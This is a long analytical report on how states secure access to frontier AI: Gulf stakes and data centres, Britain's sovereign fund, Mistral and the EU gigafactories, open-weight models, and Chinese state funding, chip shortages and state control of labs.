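MGX's stake in Anthropic did not protect Abu Dhabi's access to Fable 5 under the June restrictions, when users there lost the model along with everyone else. MGX may not keep all its shares, either. In October its board discussed selling some holdings to return money to its investors early, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026). Such sales are normal for an investment fund, but a state that wanted a lasting claim on a lab would be reluctant to sell.

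Hosting data centres gives Abu Dhabi a better claim to access. G42 is building Stargate UAE, OpenAI's first large campus outside the United States, and in November OpenAI signed four more agreements with Abu Dhabi's government bodies and companies. An enthusiastic Gulf News article, *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence*, says such partnerships give local companies early access to new tools. However, the campus needs American chips, and the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get them. If Washington forbade OpenAI to serve the country, it might lose access to OpenAI's models even though it would keep the buildings and chips.

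Gulf states have the most influence over a lab when it needs their money. Anthropic needs it much less after its listing, while OpenAI still depends on large private investors. An investor could ask OpenAI for guaranteed computing capacity or local staff in a funding deal, but couldn't ask it to ignore an export order.

### Britain's venture fund

Britain puts public money into its own companies. The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million, enough to cover Anthropic's compute commitments for about three and a half days. It usually invests £1 million to £10 million at a time and offers start-ups up to a million hours of AI chip time. That is useful for a small company, but a cluster of 100,000 chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, would use it up in ten hours.

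The fund is therefore not trying to build a British company like Anthropic. In November it backed Fractile, a chip designer based in London and Bristol, alongside investors including CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company. The round was worth over £500 million and valued Fractile at more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. If the fund kept to its usual limit of £10 million, it bought at most 0.2% of the company. Britain may gain jobs, tax revenue and perhaps a useful chip, but such a small stake would give it little say over whom Fractile supplies.

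The autumn 2026 Budget added £60 million to the fund, a sum that techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls "modest by global AI investment standards". techUK lobbies for more of this spending on behalf of technology companies, but the description is fair.

Public compute is growing faster. Britain's public AI capacity rose about tenfold within a year of January 2025, and the government has committed £2 billion to reach twenty times the original level by 2030. But Britain's main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Isambard-AI is powerful enough to adapt an open-weight model, and a group of British firms is using it to build a national model.

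Britain probably gets more influence from its AI Security Institute, which tests other countries' models and received another £120 million in the Budget. A lab that wants the institute's expertise has a reason to share a model early and take the results seriously. But the institute can't test a model that the US government won't let it see. The Budget's new biosecurity programme has the same weakness, because it will receive up to £200 million of credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic.

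### Mistral and the EU's gigafactories

The European Union has one company that tries to compete with the leading labs, the French developer Mistral. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes this as the largest share sale to private investors by a European technology company. Samsung led the round, and the co-leaders included the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. France's public investment bank and the state of Luxembourg also took part.

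€3 billion is slightly more than Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX for one month of compute at full capacity. Mistral has also borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris and committed €1.2 billion to another in Sweden, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). Customers can download Mistral's models and run them on their own computers, so they could keep using them if Mistral or its investors gave up. But the models are weaker than the American ones. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, told journalists in June that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years.

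Mistral also has backers and suppliers from outside Europe. Its shareholders include Nvidia, BlackRock and several American venture firms, and its data centre near Paris will use Nvidia chips. Abu Dhabi's MGX is a partner in its planned French computing campus, where Mistral will have priority access. France may be happy with that arrangement, since Abu Dhabi is paying for computing capacity in France.

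The EU's larger plan is to support up to seven "gigafactories", data centres with up to 100,000 advanced chips each. Seven sites of that size would together hold only about a quarter more chips than SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has. The EU expects €10 billion of public money to attract at least €20 billion of private investment. The table shows the EU's half of the public money, which member states must at least match.

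| | Up to four medium sites | Up to three large sites | Total from the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, per site | up to €100 million | up to €200 million | €1 billion |
| Second phase, per site | up to €400 million | up to €800 million | €4 billion |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 | |

Only the first €1 billion is firm, because the rest depends on an EU budget that governments have yet to agree on. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU promises to buy computing time once a site is running, worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. The EU will not help pay for construction. Suppose a site costs €5 billion, including €3 billion for equipment. Counting the member states' purchases as well, the EU's promise would mean about €1 billion of public spending on computing time, a fifth of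 the total cost. Private investors would have to raise the whole €5 billion first and then sell the remaining capacity to other customers.

Those customers may include American hyperscalers, which could run their services there without meeting all of the site's sovereignty conditions. Open Future, which campaigns for public alternatives to big technology companies, sees a contradiction in this. The criticism is reasonable, but a half-empty data centre would do even less for European independence. The EU could reduce the conflict by reserving the right to take back capacity in an emergency, as long as it compensated the tenant.

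Investors have been slow to commit, despite strong early interest. The Commission expected four or five proposals in its early survey of interest but received 77, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). It then postponed the deadline for the large sites from 12 November to 3 December and again to 30 December. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said member states had asked for time to arrange funding and contracts. She called the delay very regrettable and hoped that projects would start within a year. A Spanish headline attributed the first delay to a lack of bids, but consortia usually submit at the last moment, so having no bids three weeks before the deadline proves little.

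### Is Europe short of capital?

Many European founders and officials blame the region's capital markets more than its universities. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness found that EU households saved €1,390 billion in 2022, compared with €840 billion in the United States. Yet venture funds in the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, while American funds raised 52%. Europeans keep more of their savings in bank deposits, and each country has its own rules for pensions, taxes and bankruptcy, which makes it harder to build large funds.

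DeepMind's history supports this view. Britain had the talent to start the company in London, but its founders sold it to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Mistral's founders had worked at DeepMind and Meta before they started the company in Paris. British AI start-ups raised £6 billion of venture capital in 2025, but the government says too few of them grow into large companies, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*.

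Mistral's latest round is evidence on the other side, because investors fund companies abroad. Samsung is Korean, and MGX, which is based in Abu Dhabi, invests in California. Investors valued Mistral at about 25 times the $1 billion of annual recurring revenue it expected to pass in 2026. In early December, they were valuing Anthropic at about 24 times its annual revenue. The two revenue figures aren't strictly comparable, but investors evidently didn't apply a lower multiple to Mistral for being European, and they gave it less money mainly because it sold less.

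Supporters of the capital argument can answer that Mistral would sell more if it had received $10 billion three years ago. This is plausible, since early money pays for better models, which attract customers. But the investment would have been much riskier than it looks in hindsight.

Demand and electricity are also concerns. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that bidders for the gigafactories doubt that enough European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. European industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry, and Geiping says German power generation has fallen back to its 1985 level. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that more investment would let Europe compete with models like Fable 5. He would rather secure access through contracts tied to data centre investments,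 backed by trade threats.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times that the new money would give the company about as much compute as the Chinese labs have, according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*. If Mistral still trails those labs in two years, a shortage of capital will be a much weaker explanation for the gap.

### Open-weight models

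A state that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it whatever happens to the developer or its investors, and neither Washington nor any other foreign government can switch it off. In December 2023 Singapore launched a S$70 million (about $52 million) programme, less than a tenth the size of the British fund, to develop language models for South-East Asia. The programme adapts open-weight models to understand Indonesian, Thai and Tamil. Earlier versions were built on models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model.

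The quality of the substitute depends on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then one of the most capable open-weight models. British and American government testers compared its hacking skills with those of closed models, whose safeguards they had turned off. The same skills help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

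| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws it could use to run its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

A government would hardly notice the gap in quality when drafting letters or sorting security alerts, but the gap would be dangerous when it needs to find serious flaws in its own software before a hostile state does. Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting attacks, so a free model of this quality helps criminals as well as governments.

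A government that downloads such a model still needs chips to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 advanced chips for Kimi K3. These would cost about $2 million to $3 million at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, the range implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a large cluster. A hundred such installations, perhaps enough for a medium-sized government, would cost about $200 million to $300 million, excluding electricity and staff. Renting this capacity from an American cloud company saves money but makes the state dependent on the US government again.

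The US government might also restrict the models themselves. In July, after reports that it was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, 179 start-up founders and companies asked it to keep the models available. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a separate statement in favour of open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with these models, were lobbying for limits. An American rule could stop American companies from hosting the models for foreign customers, but it couldn't remove a copy from a server in Singapore. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough computers to run them.

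Beijing could also cut off future versions, or a developer could start charging for them, since companies that give models away still have to satisfy their funders. Mensch cites unclear upgrade cycles and possible Chinese export restrictions as reasons not to rely on Chinese models, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*. He sells competing models, but Meta's example supports his argument. Meta pioneered open-weight models, and Chinese companies have since taken the lead, so a state that had planned around Meta's next release would have had to change suppliers.

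A stored copy of the model would have covered the nineteen-day interruption in June 2026. If an interruption lasted two years, the state would end up defending its networks with a two-year-old model against attackers using newer ones.

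## Does state direction free China from dependence on investors?

China is the best available test of whether a state can get advanced AI without relying on private investors. Its government owns the largest banks and telecoms companies and can give private firms orders that an American president couldn't. Its labs are fairly close to the frontier. In May 2026, US government testers put V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). Despite the state's power, private money pays for most of the work at China's best-known labs.

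### How a guidance fund works

Chinese officials often invest through government guidance funds. A public body puts money into a fund alongside private investors, and professional managers choose which companies to buy shares in. Venture fund managers commonly receive 2% of the fund each year and 20% of its profits, which gives them a reason to look for companies that will grow (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026, *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*). The state shares both gains and losses with the other investors.

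The public body can limit the fund to certain industries, such as chips, or require it to invest locally. Suppose a city puts 200 million yuan into a fund of 1 billion yuan and requires that 300 million go to local companies. Local companies get more than the city put in, but if the best AI companies are all in another province, the fund's managers can invest only 700 million yuan in them. In January 2025 the central government encouraged local authorities to reduce or drop such quotas.

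Guidance funds spread after a 2014 budget reform made it harder for local governments to pay subsidies. Officials still needed economic growth to win promotion, so they bought shares in companies instead. By the early 2020s, state-backed funds were making around 40% of China's venture investments. By 2023, the country had over 1,800 guidance funds, which aimed to raise $1.52 trillion in total.

That sum is a target, and the funds often depart from their plans. *Promise and pitfalls of government guidance funds in China*, an article in the China Quarterly, attributes this partly to conflicting aims. Private investors want profits, the central government wants an advantage over other countries, and local leaders want to advance their careers.

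The three main national funds serve different purposes. The figures for the chip and venture funds date from their launches, and the conversions use a rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Fund | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (2025) | $8.8 billion | Shares in AI companies |
| Third national chip fund, or "Big Fund III" (2024) | 344 billion yuan ($51 billion) | Making China self-sufficient in chips |
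| National Venture Capital Guidance Fund (2025) | 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) from the central government, meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan in all | Young technology companies, over 20 years |

The chip fund is nearly six times the size of the AI fund, which suggests Beijing thinks the shortage is in chips. The venture fund can't pay for a leading lab, because it mainly backs companies worth less than 500 million yuan and invests at most 50 million yuan at a time. DeepSeek's latest funding round was over 2,000 times the fund's limit per investment.

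### Who pays for the leading labs

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and for years funded it through High-Flyer, his hedge fund. The lab rejected outside capital until 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. Venture funds and state funds therefore owned no shares in DeepSeek when its V3 and R1 models alarmed American investors in early 2025. A lab funded this way doesn't have to impress outside investors to raise its next round, but it can spend only what its owner can afford.

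By spring 2026 DeepSeek wanted more computing capacity, and rivals were hiring its researchers. Tech Times reports that Liang opened the company to investors so that he could offer employees shares. The first round raised more than $7.4 billion, including about $3 billion from Liang himself, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The technology group Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside investors. The national AI fund had planned to lead the round but put in only about $150 million, or 2% of the total.

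The state got a good deal of influence for that money. Other investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages, give up their votes and hold their stakes for five years. Only the national AI fund was exempt, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. It invested directly, received votes and may sell at any time. Its stake is too small to outvote Liang, but he has good reason to take its views seriously.

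DeepSeek's second round, in November, raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that state investors supplied more than a fifth of the money, although some stayed out because they wouldn't accept the ownership structure. Buyers included the state-owned telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom. Investors received little information and had little room to negotiate the terms. The two rounds together raised about $23 billion, a quarter of what Anthropic raised in its listing.

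Moonshot has relied on more ordinary private rounds. After raising $500 million at the end of 2025, it held over $1.4 billion in cash and was in no hurry to go public, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development*. *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation* reports that the venture arm of Meituan, a food delivery company, led a $2 billion round in May 2026 and that China Mobile took part. Alibaba and Tencent, which rent out computing power, also own shares in Moonshot, much as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic.

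In July Moonshot raised another $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. That was about 117 times its annual recurring revenue in June. Its daily sales then grew at least sixfold after it released Kimi K3. If that growth lasted, the valuation would be closer to 20 times revenue. Chinese AI investors are clearly willing to pay for growth that hasn't happened yet.

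Zhipu, now called Z.AI, and MiniMax needed money sooner. They listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised about $560 million and $620 million respectively. Z.AI had earlier taken 1.8 billion yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, but its shares still lost most of their value later in 2026.

Alibaba pays for its Qwen models mostly with money from its online shops and cloud business. Google also funds its models mostly from its existing businesses, and both companies design their own chips. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That September, it also raised about $3.2 billion from investors by selling convertible notes.

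### Do state funds choose well?

The best evidence covers state venture capital in general, and only some of it concerns AI. Cheng and colleagues assembled records of 415,662 venture investments in China and traced who owned each fund. They estimated the effects of state funds by comparing cities before and after the 2014 budget reform. Cities that had paid heavy subsidies had to cut them most, so they had the strongest reason to set up state funds.

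After the reform, cities whose subsidies had been 1% higher had 0.38% more state venture investments and 0.35% more private ones. On these estimates, a city that had subsidised companies twice as heavily as another would have about 30% more state deals and 27% more private ones. The study found that state funds attracted private money rather than driving it out. Fewer companies started in these cities, but the new ones had more capital, and other inventors cited local patents more often.

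This is good evidence against simple crowding out, but the study mostly counts deals and reports little about their returns. The reform also removed subsidies while encouraging state funds, so private investors may have come partly because subsidised companies lost an unfair advantage. The comparison between cities can't fully separate the two effects.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares the AI companies that state and private funds chose. State funds invested across more of the country and picked companies with weaker records, but those companies then grew faster. Private funds tended to follow state funds. Among AI companies that received both kinds of money, 71% got state money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*.

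State investors may have spotted promising companies that private ones missed, especially in their own regions. But small companies can show faster percentage growth while adding fewer products. A company that goes from two software products to six has tripled its output, while one that goes from 20 to 30 has grown by only half. Private investors may also follow the state because they expect a company with official backing to win public contracts. According to the Stanford brief, it is unclear whether the results justify the cost.

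State funds are also cautious. Cheng and colleagues found that these funds tend to choose older and larger companies than private funds do, presumably because an official who loses public money may have to explain the loss. In 2023, DeepSeek was a research lab with no product, run by a hedge fund manager, and an investment in it would have been hard to defend.

The best companies may not want state money. Cheng and colleagues cite a field experiment by Colonnelli and others (2024) in which fund managers and investors in China rated profiles of possible partners. The researchers varied the profiles at random and promised to match participants with real partners like those they preferred. Private fund managers disliked investors with government ties, mainly because they expected interference, and the most successful managers disliked them most. Liang's insistence on investors without votes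 fits this finding, though he made an exception for the national fund.

### A shortage of money or of chips?

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) collects estimates from Goldman Sachs, Stanford University and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The last row of the table, from the research group Epoch AI, gives each data centre's peak computing speed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

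| | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion | 7.5 times |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 times |
| Compute for training | – | – | about 16 times |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger site | about 1.2 million H100s | 81,000 H100s | 14 times |

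The private investment figures exaggerate the gap because they leave out much of what guidance funds invest. But China would still be well behind even after a large correction.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, helps distinguish a shortage of money from a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and draws 170 megawatts for its computers. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much power the site could use, and estimated the number of chips partly from Huawei's sales. These estimates are rough, but an error of 20% or 30% would matter little compared with a fourteenfold gap.

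DeepSeek's two funding rounds would pay for more than three such sites. Matching Colossus 2 at Horinger's cost per unit of computing would cost about $91 billion, less than the four big Chinese technology companies plan to spend in 2026. China could afford a site of that size, but it would need about 1.6 million of the chips that Horinger uses.

Huawei can't easily make that many chips because they need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly and which Chinese factories produce in small amounts. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Huawei's chips would therefore provide about 1% as much total computing power as Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would reach only about 11%.

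Chinese factories also make a higher proportion of defective chips. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that 26% of the 7-nanometre chips from SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, are usable, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. Money can reduce defects over several years by paying for engineers and equipment, which is the chip fund's purpose. But it can't produce next year's chips if foreign suppliers aren't allowed to sell China the best machines.

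A Chinese lab with more money could rent more compute abroad, unless the US government blocked such rentals. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including 1 million rented through foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The rented portion could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

Beijing has also deliberately made the shortage worse. Heffernan, citing Reuters, notes that regulators told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. President Trump has said that Beijing broadly refuses to let companies buy Nvidia's H200, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. These rules guarantee customers for Huawei and may pay off in ten years. Until then, a lab that relies on state-funded data centres gets slower chips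 than it could have had with private money.

A lack of capital shows more clearly in pay. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that salaries at Chinese labs are roughly an eighth of those at American labs. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. But the shortages of capital and chips are connected, since researchers also prefer labs where they have enough chips to try their ideas. A lab that can't buy more chips also has less reason to raise money. An analyst quoted in Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* said DeepSeek has no reason to match American budgets because it can't get the best American hardware.

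### Control without shares

Beijing can control a lab's most important decisions, such as who may invest, without owning the lab. In April 2026 regulators told several companies, including the AI start-ups Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American money unless the government approved it, according to The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs permission before its existing shareholders sell to Americans. Washington restricts many of the same investments, so the labs have lost a large source of capital.

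The securities regulator can also influence listings. Companies must register with it before selling shares on Shanghai's Star Market, as DeepSeek plans to do, and so must most Chinese companies that list abroad. This gives DeepSeek, like Anthropic before its listing, an extra reason to keep officials happy.

Beijing used these powers on Manus, an AI company that started in China, even after it had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion, but Beijing demanded that Meta undo the deal and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China. Rules that took effect on 1 June 2026 let officials review transfers of capital, technology and staff abroad, including training courses for foreigners, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026).

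Leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also need approval to travel abroad, as The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported in May. By September the requirement covered the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Unlike Washington, Beijing can therefore keep researchers in the country, but it can't make them do good work. Ambitious engineers may also now emigrate before they become important enough to need permission.

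Officials have also considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July to discuss it, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Under such limits, the labs would lose foreign customers and depend more on investors or the state.

The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering" and argues that it gives Beijing little reason to nationalize its labs. Officials can also influence a lab through government orders, access to public computing capacity and model registration. But they risk steering too much. A lab that has to satisfy several ministries may lose its best people and try fewer new ideas, however much compute the state gives it.

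### Could Beijing do without private investors?

If private investors abandoned Chinese AI, the state could probably keep the leading labs going. DeepSeek's two rounds came to about 156 billion yuan, less than half the capital of the chip fund, and state-owned companies were already among the buyers. Beijing could tell more state-owned companies to invest without asking a parliament that might refuse. In that sense, Beijing depends on private investors much less than Washington does, partly because Chinese labs cost much less to run.

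State funds are also steadier than private ones. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Chen and others (2025) which found that government venture capital in China helped sustain innovation during downturns. But venture investment in China still fell for three years in a row, to $48.9 billion in 2024, the lowest since at least 2016, according to CNBC's *DeepSeek AI cranks open the spigots on Chinese venture capital*. DeepSeek's breakthrough then revived investment. Liang's hedge fund had paid for its models, and none of the country's over 1,800 guidance funds owned the lab.

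China's experience weakens the claim that only private capital can pay for advanced AI, but supports the more modest claim that private owners are good at starting labs and taking unusual risks. The Chinese government seems to agree, since it had the money to buy a large part of DeepSeek but settled for a small stake with voting rights. Whether state money alone could take a lab to the frontier is still unknown, because a Chinese lab would be short of chips whoever paid for it.

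China's lower costs may also depend on American investors. Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress estimate that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, although the American lead in training compute should put them about 13 months behind. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The estimate is uncertain, and China rejects American accusations of malicious distillation. But if the estimate is roughly right, investors in American labs have been paying for part of China's progress, and Chinese labs would advance more slowly if they stopped.
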